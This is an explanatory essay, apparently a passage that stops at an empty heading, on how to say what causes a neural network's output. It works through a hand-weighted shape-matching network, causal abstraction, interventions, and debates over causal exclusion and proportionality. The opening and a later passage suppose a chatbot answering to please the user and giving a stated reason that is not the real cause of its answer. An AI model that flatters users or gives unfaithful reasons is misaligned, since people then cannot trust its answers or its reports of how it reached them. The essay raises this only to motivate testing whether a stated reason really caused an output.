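# Reasons, Features and Mechanisms: What Causes a Neural Network's Output?

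## What does it mean to explain an output by a reason or by a mechanism?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by repeated multiplication and addition. Programmers train it with a procedure that gradually adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit many examples, rather than writing down how to do a particular task. The large language models behind chatbots are neural networks that take in text as numbers and output numbers used to choose the next piece of text. Because nobody designed the steps in between, there is usually no ready answer to why a network produced one output rather than another, and people who try to explain it use very different vocabularies.

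Suppose a user describes two pairs of shapes to a chatbot, a circle with a circle and a square with a square, and asks whether the same relation holds within each pair. The chatbot prints "Yes". Here are four explanations of that output.

1. The program multiplied the input numbers by its stored numbers, added up the products, did the same again many times over, and the number for "Yes" came out highest.
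2. A pattern of internal activity that stands for sameness was strongly present, and it pushed up the number for "Yes".
3. The program compared the shapes in the first pair, compared the shapes in the second pair, and then compared the two results.
4. The chatbot answered "Yes" because both pairs match, which is the reason it printed when the user asked. Or, if a more suspicious observer is right, it answered "Yes" because it aims to please the user.

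These explanations could all be true at once, but they imply different outputs in other cases. If the suspicious observer is right, a user who plainly hoped for "No" might well have got "No". If the program only compares the pairs, the user's hopes make no difference. So it matters which explanations describe a cause of the output, and how anyone could find out.

A network does its arithmetic in stages called *layers*. Each layer consists of units (neurons), and each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by *weights*, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's *activation*. Weights are fixed after training, while activations change with the input. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*. The weights, the activations and the arithmetic together make up the *low-level mechanism*.

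A *feature* is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. To measure how strongly a feature is present along a direction, researchers multiply each activation by a fixed number and add the results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, liken features to subatomic particles, since researchers have to posit them and then look for them. A *high-level variable* is a quantity in a coarser description of the network, such as whether two shapes match, and its value depends on many activations together.

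The fourth explanation on the list needs its own terms. Many language models write text before they answer, called the *chain of thought*, and then read it as input while they continue. A *stated reason* is a reason or goal that a model gives for its output, either in the chain of thought or afterwards. An *attributed goal* is a goal that an observer ascribes to the model to explain its behaviour, whether or not the model states it.

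### A network small enough to run by hand

Psychologists have used the shape puzzle to test for abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees can solve it, though chimpanzees and two-year-olds need some explicit symbolic help, and pigeons have so far failed. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a tiny network that solves the puzzle. They chose its weights by hand, without training, so that a reader can see how everything works.

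The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The inputs x1, x2, x3 and x4 are each 0 or 1, which can be read as "circle" and "square". The first pair is x1 and x2, and the second is x3 and x4. Every hidden and output unit applies ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The units of the first hidden layer are h1 to h4, and those of the second are k1 to k4. In the weights below, each row belongs to a sending unit and each column to a receiving one.

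```
W1 (inputs to first hidden layer)
             h1    h2    h3    h4
from x1       1    -1     0     0
from x2      -1     1     0     0
from x3       0     0     1    -1
from x4       0     0    -1     1

W2 (first to second hidden layer)
             k1    k2    k3    k4
from h1       1    -1     1     0
from h2       1    -1     1     0
from h3      -1     1     0     1
from h4      -1     1     0     1

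W3 (second hidden layer to output)
             y
from k1       1
from k2       1
from k3      -0.99
from k4      -0.99
```

The first hidden layer contains ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x4) and ReLU(x4 − x3). Each pair gets two units because ReLU throws away negative differences: whichever shape has the larger number, one of the two units catches the difference and the other stays at 0. Their sum is the size of the gap. Write a = |x1 − x2| for the gap in the first pair and b = |x3 − x4| for the gap in the second. The second hidden layer then contains ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output is

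y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

An output of 0 means "same relation", and anything above 0 means "different relation". Two runs:

| Step | Input 1, 0, 0, 1 | Input 1, 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Gaps a and b | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Total at the output, before ReLU | −1.98 | 0.01 |
| Output | 0 (same relation) | 0.01 (different relation) |

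In the left-hand run, neither pair matches, so the relation is the same in both pairs. In the right-hand run, the first pair matches and the second does not.

The minus signs in the last matrix are essential, and any version of this example with plain 0.99 there is missing them. With plus signs, the left-hand run would end at 1.98, which is the wrong answer. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling, Zur and colleagues, 2025) confirms the minus signs, since they appear in the corresponding terms of its formula for the output of the larger network from which the example derives. The value is 0.99 because with exactly 1 the right-hand run would end at 1 − 1 = 0, and the network could no longer distinguish a mixed case from the others.

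The algorithm that these weights carry out uses two high-level variables, B1 ("the first pair matches") and B2 ("the second pair matches"). It computes both and answers "same relation" if they have the same value. B1 corresponds to the first two units of the first hidden layer and is true when their activations are equal. B2 corresponds to the other two units of that layer in the same way. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. The network also has simple features. For example, the sum of the first two activations is a direction in the first hidden layer that stands for a mismatch in the first pair.

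### A complete account that explains little

The weights and the table above are a complete record of how those two outputs were computed. Anyone with access to a network, however large, can produce the same kind of record for any of its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find it paradoxical that researchers know every weight exactly, can repeat any run with identical results and can change any number at any point, yet do not understand the system. They compare these researchers to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move each atom at will.

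Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels of analysis from the vision theorist David Marr to describe what is missing. The computational level concerns what a process is for and why its strategy suits that purpose. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and the representations it works on. The implementation level concerns how a physical system carries out the procedure. For a neural network, the implementation level is matrix multiplication on computer chips. They argue that researchers know essentially everything there is to know formally about this level, and that the gaps in their knowledge are at the other two.

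They argue that a complete record explains so little partly because understanding involves compression. A table of a pendulum's positions can be any length, but an equation and a starting point are enough to reproduce it. A forward-pass trace is like the table. They concede that understanding takes more than brevity, since a zip file is also shorter than the original and nobody learns anything from reading one.

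The account that Geiger and colleagues adopt seems more useful here, because it comes with a test. On this account, explaining an output means finding what made a difference to it, so that we can answer questions about what would have happened had things been different. With the weights, we can answer any such question by changing something and running the network again, but we get only one answer at a time and no sign of which changes matter. By contrast, the explanation "B1 and B2 had different values" covers half of the sixteen possible inputs.

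People can rarely spot a trained network's algorithm by looking at its weights. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* states that looking at the weights of a network trained on this task "provides no insight" into whether it runs the pair-comparing algorithm. The first version of that work, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), prints the weights of one such network, which takes each shape as two numbers. The weights fill several large matrices of decimals, and the first row of the first matrix begins 2.1754, −0.71769, −2.1649, 0.68584.

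That verdict is slightly too strong for the first matrix. In every row, four of the eight entries are close to zero, and the other four form two pairs of nearly opposite numbers, as in the row just quoted. A unit would need weights like these to subtract one shape in a pair from the other. But only a reader who already suspects that the network compares pairs of shapes can find the comparison among the sixty-four entries, and the later matrices show nothing as clear, even to that reader.

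The low-level description can also reveal failures that the algorithm hides. When the inputs to the hand-made network are 200, 0, 1 and 0, neither pair matches, so the algorithm gives "same relation". But the network's arithmetic gives |200 − 1| − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means "different relation". The network fails whenever one gap is more than 199 times the other and neither is zero. No one would expect this from the description "it compares the two pairs", which is correct for inputs of 0 and 1. Finding where that description stops being correct required examining the weights.

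### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Causal models give "made a difference" a precise sense. A *causal model* consists of a set of variables, each with its possible values, and one mechanism for each variable. A mechanism is a rule that determines the variable's value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. The small network is a causal model with thirteen variables, and the algorithm is one with seven (the four inputs, B1, B2 and the answer). We run either model by starting with the variables that have no parents and working forward.

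An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. If we fix B2 at "true" in the algorithm, for example, x3 and x4 no longer influence it, but everything downstream still follows its own rule. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. To evaluate one in a causal model, we make the intervention and run the model again.

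In the right-hand run from the table, the input is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the output is 0.01. To find out whether the output would have been different if the first pair had not matched, we can leave the inputs alone and set the first hidden unit to 1, the value it has whenever x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. The first hidden layer is then 1, 0, 0, 1, the rest of the calculation is the same as in the left-hand run, and the output is 0. The corresponding change in the algorithm is to set B1 to false. B2 is already false on this input, so the two now have the same value and the answer becomes "same relation". The change therefore has the same effect in both models.

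Such agreement distinguishes an account of how a network works from a summary of its behaviour. A rival algorithm for the same task adds up the four inputs and answers "same relation" if the total is even. For inputs of 0 and 1, it gives the right answer in all sixteen cases without comparing any inputs, so no list of inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the pair-comparing algorithm. But the pair-comparing algorithm correctly predicts the result of the experiment just described. The rival makes no prediction about it, because it has no step at which one could change whether the first pair matches while leaving the inputs as they are.

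*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents much of interpretability research in these terms. The network, with its nodes and weights, is the low-level causal model, and a researcher's hypothesis about the algorithm is the high-level one. The hypothesis succeeds to the extent that the two models are causally consistent, a relation called *causal abstraction*. For large language models, researchers hope only for approximate causal abstraction. When they intervene, they usually set activations to values taken from a run on another input (an *interchange intervention*).

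Geiger and colleagues assume that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, and they acknowledge that some philosophers of computation, including Gualtiero Piccinini, reject this. Someone who agrees with Piccinini could accept all the numbers above and still deny that they show what the network computes. The disagreement matters less for the question of what caused an output.

### One high-level fact, several low-level states

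B1 is determined by the network's activations rather than being a fourteenth unit, so it cannot change unless some activation changes. Philosophers call this relation *supervenience*, meaning that high-level facts cannot differ unless low-level facts differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* illustrates it with a Mona Lisa from a dot-matrix printer. Nobody could alter the picture while leaving every dot in place. Most physicalists hold that mental states depend on brain states in this way. The claim is much less controversial for networks, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi state outright that a network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts about it.

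The hidden activations determine whether B1 is true, but not the other way round. If an input begins 1, 0, the first two hidden activations are 1 and 0, and B1 is false. If it begins 0, 1, the activations are 0 and 1, and B1 is again false. Each of these low-level states is a *realizer* of the high-level state "the first pair does not match", which means it is the particular state that makes the high-level one obtain on a given occasion. A high-level state with more than one possible realizer is *multiply realizable*. Hunger is a common example in philosophy, because a human and a shark can both be hungry for fish while quite different things happen in their nervous systems. Many philosophers conclude that hunger cannot be identical with any one kind of neural activity.

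In the small network, only one state of the first hidden layer, 0, 0, realizes "the first pair matches." Geiger and colleagues define B1 by whether the two activations are equal, so 1, 1 would also qualify, but no input produces it. If an experimenter forces the layer into that state, the later layers respond as they do to a mismatch. The translation between levels therefore holds only for states that the network can reach by itself, a restriction that Geiger and colleagues build into their definition.

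The activations 1 and 0 do not *cause* B1 to be false. They occur at the same moment as B1 being false, and on that occasion the mismatch in the first pair consists only of those two activations. B1 and the activations both seem to cause the output, but the activations are plainly sufficient by themselves, which casts doubt on B1's role as a cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used the corresponding point about minds to argue that high-level causes have nothing left to contribute.

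### Having a reason and acting for it

In the classic treatment of reasons, from 1963, Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a student wants to impress the teacher, which is a reason to ask a question in class, but he asks one because he wants to know the answer. Both wishes are real and either would make sense of what he did, but the wish to impress the teacher played no part in his asking.

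We can't tell from the content of the two wishes which one was idle. The natural way to distinguish them is to say that only one of them caused the question. The encyclopedia credits Davidson with using this argument to overturn a consensus against mental causation.

Whether a reason caused the output is therefore an empirical question. A reason can be good, fit the output and be sincerely avowed by the agent without having caused the output. To tell whether it did, one has to know what would have happened without it, for example whether the student would still have asked his question if he had not cared about the teacher's opinion. Davidson's distinction leaves open how to establish this, and the interventions described above are one way. They can miss a cause if either of the student's wishes would have been enough by itself, because he would still ask the question when one was removed.

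A network can contain information that plays no part in producing its output, much like the student's idle wish. Suppose we add a fifth unit to the second hidden layer of the small network, with another copy of the gap a as its value and an outgoing weight of 0. The unit carries perfect information about whether the first pair matches, but changing it can't affect the output. In real networks, researchers often look for information with a *probe*, a separate model that they train to read a concept off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* warns that this does not guarantee that the network's behaviour depends on it. The distinction between having a reason and acting for it therefore has a counterpart for features, even if we don't attribute reasons or goals to the network.

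We can ask two questions about a stated reason, such as the chatbot's statement that both pairs match. The first is whether the statement helped produce the "Yes". It can have done so only if it was printed before the answer, as part of the chain of thought, because later text can't influence an answer already given. The second is whether the statement is true of what went on inside the chatbot, meaning that a match in both pairs in fact made the difference to the answer. If it is, the stated reason is *faithful*, whether it was printed before or after the answer.

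A sound argument in the output settles neither point. The encyclopedia describes a machine that prints random syllogisms. After a million invalid ones, it happens to print a valid one about humans, animals and mortality. The premises support the conclusion, but the machine did not print the conclusion because they support it. Judging from the text alone, a chatbot that prints a good argument and then the right answer could be doing something similar. That seems unlikely for a puzzle about circles and squares, but less unlikely when the user has already revealed which answer they want.

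The chatbot is easier to experiment on than the student. Nobody can remove the student's wish to impress the teacher, leave the rest of him unchanged, and run the lesson again. With a network, an experimenter can swap a shape, edit the chain of thought or overwrite an activation, and then compare the answers.

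## Does a complete low-level account leave the reason nothing to do?

An experimenter makes B1 false in the small network by overwriting an activation. The activations alone are enough to produce the new answer, so B1 may have played no part in causing it.

Jaegwon Kim raised the same doubt about beliefs and desires. In *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, Corry (2013) calls Kim's *exclusion argument* the major hurdle for *non-reductive physicalism*, the view that mental states depend entirely on physical states but are not identical to them. The corresponding view about networks is that features depend on activations and are not identical to them, but still cause outputs.

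The argument carries over easily because it relies on few assumptions about minds and only an ordinary understanding of causes. Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, quotes Kim's remark that "we do not require much heavy-duty metaphysics" to appreciate the problem.

### The four principles

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem as four principles that are plausible one by one but seem unable to be true together.

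1. *Mental causation*: some events have mental causes. Jennie eats a peach because she wants one.
2. *Physical completeness*: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Nerve signals made the muscles in Jennie's arm contract.
3. *Irreducibility*: the mental causes of behaviour are distinct from its physical causes.
4. *Exclusion*: an event cannot have two sufficient causes at once, except in a genuine case of *overdetermination*, where independent causes converge on it.

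Completeness implies that the events in Jennie's nervous system were sufficient for her to eat the peach. Irreducibility implies that her desire was distinct from those events. Her desire depended on her brain, so it was not an independent second cause, and this does not seem to be a case of overdetermination. Exclusion then implies that her desire played no part in causing her to eat the peach, which contradicts mental causation.

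Suppose a network receives the input 1, 0, 0, 0, where the first pair does not match and the second does. The first hidden layer is 1, 0, 0, 0 and the second is 1, 0, 1, 0. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "different relation". We want to say that the mismatch in the first pair helped cause this output, but the first hidden layer was sufficient for the output. And the mismatch seems distinct from the activations 1, 0, because 0, 1 would also have been a mismatch.

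The case for completeness in people rests indirectly on conservation laws in physics and on neuroscience's success in tracing behaviour to the brain. In a network, anyone can check completeness by recomputing the forward pass. *Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake 2024) sets a demanding standard for such a check. Every possible value of the low-level cause, not just the actual one, must be sufficient for its effect, and must remain so when high-level variables are added to the model. The first hidden layer meets this standard. Whatever values its four numbers take, they fix the second layer and therefore the output, and someone who knows them can't improve the prediction by learning whether B1 is true.

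A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so its activations fix only the probability of each word. This randomness doesn't strengthen the case that the feature causes the output. Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, notes that little changes if completeness requires only that physical events fix the probabilities.

It doesn't help much either that B1 is only a partial cause, since a mismatch in the first pair leads to "different relation" only if the second pair matches. The encyclopedia mentions that the exclusion principle, which concerns sufficient causes, leaves room for partial ones, but it also gives a broader version that rules them out, under which an effect with a sufficient cause has no other cause, whether partial or sufficient. The broader version is harder to believe. Weslake points out that most causes in most sciences are sufficient only in the circumstances,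 and he sees no reason to ask more of mental causes.

A feature cannot cause a later feature without also affecting the activations that make up the later one. In the small network, for example, the sum of the first two activations in the second hidden layer is a feature that measures how far the gaps in the two pairs differ. The earlier mismatch can affect that sum only by affecting those two activations, which already have a sufficient cause in the first hidden layer. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, accepts the corresponding step in Kim's argument but rejects the conclusion.

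### What each way out costs

Descartes avoided the conflict by denying that the physical account is complete, since he thought the mind acts on the body from outside the physical order. A network's low-level account would be incomplete in this way only if, in some run, the hardware worked correctly but recomputing the activations did not give the output. No one has reason to expect such a run, so three other ways to resolve the conflict remain.

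We can identify the feature with its realizer. As Block reads him, Kim took roughly this view of mental states other than conscious experiences. On this view, "thought" picks out whatever physical property plays the right role in a given kind of creature. On the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the mismatch would be the activations 1, 0, so it would cause whatever they cause, and there would be no second cause to exclude. But on the input 0, 1, 0, 0, the mismatch would have to be the activations 0, 1. The same name would then refer to two features, and no single feature would explain both outputs.

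Block calls this move fragmenting the higher level, and he thinks it needs more justification than Kim gives it. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, and they break in different ways. But while they remain rigid, both obey the same law of conservation of angular momentum, and rigidity seems to play the same causal role in both. The small network is an especially clear case because its first two hidden units have identical outgoing weights. No later unit can respond differently to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so splitting the mismatch in two would draw a distinction that doesn't affect anything the network does afterwards.

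A better candidate for identity is the sum of the two activations, which is 1 in both cases. This works for one network, but less well for comparing networks. Another network could solve the same puzzle with different weights and record a mismatch in a different combination of activations. Then saying "both networks detect a mismatch in the first pair" would not attribute the same property to both.

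We can instead accept that the feature is idle. In the philosophy of mind this view is called *epiphenomenalism*, and few people are willing to accept it. The encyclopedia quotes Jerry Fodor's description of the loss of mental causation as "the end of the world". For networks, the problem is more mundane. The extra unit described earlier holds a copy of the first gap, but its outgoing weight is 0, so the copy can't affect the output. If every feature is idle, we need a new word for the difference between that copy and the gap itself, and we would use the new word just as we used "cause" before.

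The remaining option is to reject exclusion and say that a feature and its realizer can both be causes. Bennett defends this position, which she calls *compatibilism*, but she insists that its supporters must explain how this case differs from ordinary overdetermination, rather than simply declare that the two causes are distinct but do not compete.

### Two causes of a fire

The encyclopedia's example of genuine overdetermination is a house that burns down after a lit match drops into the rubbish just as lightning strikes. The match and the lightning are independent, and either alone would have burned the house down. If every action had a mental and a physical cause related in this way, it would be an extraordinary run of coincidences.

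Bennett's test, which she first proposed in 2003, makes the difference precise. Suppose that m and p are each sufficient for an effect e. They overdetermine e only if both of these conditionals are true:

- If m had happened without p, e would still have happened.
- If p had happened without m, e would still have happened.

They must also be *non-vacuously* true. A conditional is vacuously true when its "if" clause describes something impossible. Bennett offers the test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for overdetermination, and it does not depend on any theory of causation.

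The small network gives examples of several possible results. In every network row below, the input is 1, 0, 0, 0 and e is the output 0.01.

| m and p | m without p | p without m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The match and the lightning | The house burns | The house burns | Overdetermination |
| The mismatch in the first pair and the match in the second | Output 0 | Output 0 | Joint causes |
| The idle copy of the gap and the rest of its layer | Output 0, if the rest is set to 0 | Output 0.01 | Only the rest of the layer is a cause |
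| The mismatch in the first pair and the activations 1, 0 | Output 0.01, with activations 0, 1 | Impossible | No overdetermination |

The last row matters most. The mismatch consists in the two activations being unequal, so nobody can remove it while keeping them at 1 and 0, whereas the match and the lightning have no such connection.

Bennett's defence also covers cases where the physical state p can occur without the mental state m. Many brain states realize a mental state only in the right surroundings. The nerve fibres involved in pain could fire in a petri dish without anyone being in pain. But then no hand would jerk back from a stove, so the "p without m" conditional is false rather than vacuous. The surroundings that make the firing a pain also let it move the hand. Someone might similarly say that the activations 1, 0 count as detecting a mismatch only when later layers use them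 in a comparison. If the connections to those layers were cut, the activations would remain but would no longer produce 0.01.

The test has a possible counterexample, which Bennett credits to Martin Jones. Billy and Suzy are in a firing squad. Billy doesn't want to be the only killer, so he aims at the victim only if Suzy has already fired, and otherwise shoots into the air. He stands closer, so both bullets arrive together. The death looks overdetermined, but if Billy had fired without Suzy, the victim would have lived. Bennett replies that the relevant event is Billy's firing *at the victim*, which would have been enough on its own. That seems a fair answer, but it shows that the test's result can depend on how we describe the causes.

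Passing the test in the table also removes only one objection to calling the mismatch a cause. Bennett stresses that answering the exclusion argument requires showing only that mental events could cause things without creating a problem, not that they do. Whether the mismatch is a cause depends on what happens to the output when somebody changes it.

### Can anyone change B1 itself?

Changing it turns out to be the difficulty. James Woodward's book of 2003 defines an intervention more strictly than "setting a variable from outside", and Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, uses that definition to build a new exclusion argument. An intervention on X that tests whether X causes Y must satisfy four conditions:

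1. It causes X.
2. It overrides the other causes of X, so that X depends only on the intervention.
3. It affects Y only by a route that goes through X.
4. It is statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts by a route avoiding X.

The last two conditions guard against confounding. If the patients who received a drug also received better food, we could learn little about the drug from their recovery. The definition of a cause also requires Y to change under such an intervention while other variables, except those on the route from X to Y, stay fixed.

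To test whether B1 causes the output, we need to intervene on it. With the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first two hidden activations are 1 and 0, and B1 is false. To make B1 true, we have to make the two activations equal, for example by setting the first to 0. But that unit feeds three units in the second hidden layer, so it is itself a cause of the output. B1 does not cause the unit's value, so the intervention affects the output by a route that avoids B1, like the food in the drug trial. Holding the activations at 1 and 0 would block that route, but then B1 can't change. No intervention meets the conditions, so under the 2003 definition B1 does not cause the output.

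The same reasoning applies to every high-level variable that depends on activations without being identical to them. It also requires a weaker assumption than Kim's argument, as Baumgartner points out in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, because the activations need only be a cause of the output, not a sufficient cause. Baumgartner thinks scientific investigation should settle whether high-level causes exist. If a definition rules them out in advance, he concludes that there is a problem with either the definition or the claim that high-level properties are irreducible, not that high-level causes are unreal.

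Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had already argued that experimenters should hold fixed the common causes of X and Y, but not X's own realizer. Holding the realizer fixed would require comparing the actual situation with one in which the realizer is present and X is absent, which is impossible. Baumgartner replies that this abandons Woodward's 2003 theory without supplying a replacement. He considers a weaker theory that applies only when the required interventions are possible. It no longer implies that B1 is idle, but it doesn't imply that B1 is a cause either, so it doesn't give defenders of high-level causes the support they wanted.

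Woodward sides with Shapiro and Sober. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), he argues that exclusion arguments rest on mistakes about what to hold fixed. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), he rejects the requirement that an intervention on an upper-level variable leave its realizer unchanged. On his amended account, the intervention changes both, so setting the first hidden unit to 0 is how one makes B1 true, and the changed activation is not a confounder.

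Weslake's precise definition along these lines keeps the first two conditions and limits the last two to causal models that contain the intervention, X and Y. He also lets variables appear together in a model only if any selection of them, short of all of them, can be set to every combination of their values. B1 and the first two hidden activations break this rule, because nobody can make B1 true while the activations are 1 and 0. No model can therefore contain all three, so the two activations never appear as a rival route in a model that contains B1. The seven-variable algorithm for the puzzle is a model that contains B1, and changing B1 in it changes the answer.

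Weslake's main defence of this exclusion, which may look question-begging, is that causal claims should be judged against ideal experiments. An experimenter controls for food in a drug trial because food and drug can vary separately, and it makes no sense to require the same control for variables that can't. He adds that scientists do not in practice control for the realizers of the properties they study. And for any variable we can define others logically tied to it, so if we had to hold all of those fixed, nothing would count as a cause. He doesn't claim that these arguments are decisive together, but they seem to me stronger than the case for the original conditions.

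The amended definition also doesn't make every high-level variable a cause. The activations also fully determine which member of a mismatched first pair has the larger number, but switching them from 1, 0 to 0, 1 changes which number is larger without changing the output, whatever the second pair is. The idle copy of the gap isn't a cause either. It can vary independently of the other units in its layer, so it belongs in a model with them, and in that model it makes no difference to the output.

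"Make B1 false" does not specify which unequal activations to use. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, both 1, 0 and 0, 1 change the output to 0. But 200, 0 makes one gap 200 times the other, which is too lopsided for the network, and the answer stays "different relation". For inputs of 0 and 1, all the realizers agree, so the effect of making B1 false is well defined. Outside that range, an experimenter who reports only that B1 was made false has left out which activations were used, and the effect can depend on them.

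### Reasons about shapes

These replies work for B1 because its value depends only on activations. They are harder to extend to reasons, because reasons are about things. When the chatbot prints that both pairs match, it is talking about circles and squares. In the small network, an input of 1 stands for a square only because the person who set up the puzzle chose that code. If they had used 0 for blue and 1 for red, the activations 1, 0 would have stood for a difference in colour, and the output would still have been 0.01.

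Once the activations are given, it makes no difference that they concern shapes. Block borrows a parallel example from Fred Dretske, in which a singer shatters a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The glass breaks because of the sound's pitch and loudness, not its meaning.

Weslake uses *externalism* for views on which a mental state depends partly on something beyond the physical cause that suffices for the behaviour. He notes that most theories that lead people to irreducibility are externalist. The defence of B1 no longer works for these theories, because what a state represents and its activations can vary separately and so can appear in one model. If we keep the activations fixed in that model and change the code, the network represents something else but its output stays the same.

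An externalist can choose a different model that contains the code, what the network represents and the output, but not the activations. With the code fixed, the only way to change what the network represents from "the first two shapes differ" to "the first two shapes match" is to change the activations, and then the output changes. Under interventionist definitions, one such model is enough for something to count as a cause. Weslake accepts that this answers the exclusion argument, but he thinks it exposes a weakness in interventionism.

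Bennett's test gives an equally uncomfortable result here, because it no longer rules out overdetermination. The output would still have been 0.01 with the same activations and a code for colours, or with a mismatch in shape and the activations 0, 1. Both conditionals are true, and neither is vacuous. The test is only a necessary condition, so this doesn't establish overdetermination. But the possibility makes it safer to say that the inequality of two activations caused an output than that a belief about shapes did.

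### Does the causal work drain into the hardware?

People who keep exclusion despite these replies, and say that only the weights and activations cause the output, face the same argument one level down. An activation is a number that a computer stores as a pattern of bits, and the bits consist of electrical states in a chip. Those electrical states are sufficient for the printed answer. A different chip can store the same number differently, so the activation has more than one possible realizer. Everything that counted against B1 therefore counts against the activations too, and if activations exclude features, the electrical states exclude activations.

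Weslake finds the same pattern throughout the sciences. A complete physical account leaves biology nothing to add, a complete biological account leaves neuroscience nothing to add, and so on upwards. If exclusion threatens mental causes, it threatens every cause that doesn't appear in the most basic complete account.

Block extends the argument to lower levels. Physicists have not settled whether there is a most basic level or whether matter divides into smaller parts forever. If it divides forever, the exclusion principle implies that each level loses its causal powers to the one below, so nothing causes anything. A tobacco company's lawyer could then argue that, because the physics is unsettled, we do not yet know whether cancer ever causes death. Block assumes we would all reject this defence, and he blames the exclusion principle for making it possible.

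Kim had anticipated some of this in 1998, and Block discusses two of his replies. One is that a person's mental and neural properties are on the same level because they belong to the same object, whereas a single cell's properties belong to something smaller. Causal powers therefore don't drain from people into cells. Block answers that they can still drain from one property of a person to another, and Kim himself concedes that a problem of exclusion within a level remains. Kim's reply would help little with a computer, because activations and electrical states are both properties of the whole chip.

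Kim's other reply relies on *micro-based properties*, which consist in having certain parts arranged in a certain way. If being water just is being composed of H2O, the two are the same property, so no causal power drains from one to the other. Block objects that many higher-level properties can be composed in more than one way, which rules out the identity. For example, an activation of 1 can't be identical with a particular arrangement of charges if another chip realizes it with a different arrangement. Kim could treat an activation of 1 on one chip and an activation of 1 on the other as different properties, but then the two chips would have no activations in common, even when running the same program.

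In *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* (2003), Kim answers Block and slightly reformulates his own argument. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) still count exclusion among the most prominent objections to mental causation.

A network's arithmetic is exact and fully specified, but real computers only approximate it, so it isn't the lowest level of description. In standard double precision, 1 − 0.99 comes out as roughly 0.010000000000000009, because the machine can't store 0.99 exactly. The error is harmless here, but it shows that the arithmetic describes the hardware accurately only within limits, much as the pair-comparing algorithm describes the arithmetic.

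Another way to defend a floor is to require more of causes. Kim thought of causation as *production*, in which a cause generates its effect, and many accounts of production involve a transfer of energy. His critics often prefer *dependence*, which requires only that the effect would have been different without the cause. Russo reports Kim's view that human agency requires mental causes to be productive, and disputes it because the path from a mental event to a movement includes an absence, which can't transfer anything. Bennett thinks that moving to dependence does not by itself defeat exclusion, and the house fire supports her view, since it remains overdetermined on either account. But requiring production does not support the claim that activations are causes and features are not, because activations are numbers, and numbers don't transfer energy as the currents in a chip do.

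So the fact that the activations are sufficient for the output is a poor reason to prefer them to features as its causes. There might still be a better reason, and Stephen Yablo, and later Christian List and Peter Menzies, looked for one in how closely the description of a cause fits its effect.

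## How much detail belongs in the cause of an output?

Yablo's best-known example is a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck at red targets of any shade and at nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did she peck because the target was red or because it was scarlet? Its being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but she would also have pecked at a crimson target, so "scarlet" includes a detail that made no difference.

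In 1992 Yablo proposed that a cause must be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it contains enough detail to account for the effect and no more. He concluded that when a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet target, the target's being red causes the peck and, more controversially, its being scarlet does not. If features relate to activations as red relates to scarlet, a feature can be a better candidate for the cause of an output than the activations that realize it.

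His definitions rest on one relation. A candidate cause x *screens off* another candidate y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* gives the rest, adapted from a paper Yablo published in 1997:

- A property is *required* by an effect if no more general version of the property screens it off.
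- A property is *enough* for an effect if it screens off every more specific version of itself.
- A property is proportional to an effect if it is both required and enough.

Red is both enough and required. If the target had been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, and the same is true for every other shade of red, so red is enough. If the target had been brightly coloured but not red, it might have been green, and she would have ignored it, so being brightly coloured is not enough. No more general property screens off red, so red is also required. Scarlet is not required, because red screens it off.

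Yablo (2001), in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, applies this to minds by treating a mental state as a kind of part of its physical realizer. Suppose Socrates guzzled the hemlock. Guzzling is drinking in a particular way, so the guzzling includes the drinking. Yablo calls the drinking an *intensive part* of the guzzling, as opposed to a part in space or time. A whole doesn't make its intensive parts causally irrelevant. If a pigeon pecks at a red, round patch, the redness is still relevant even though being red and round was sufficient for the peck. If someone with a headache would still have winced had a different brain state realized the headache, then the headache is more proportional to the wince than the brain state is.

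### A high-level cause that excludes its realizer

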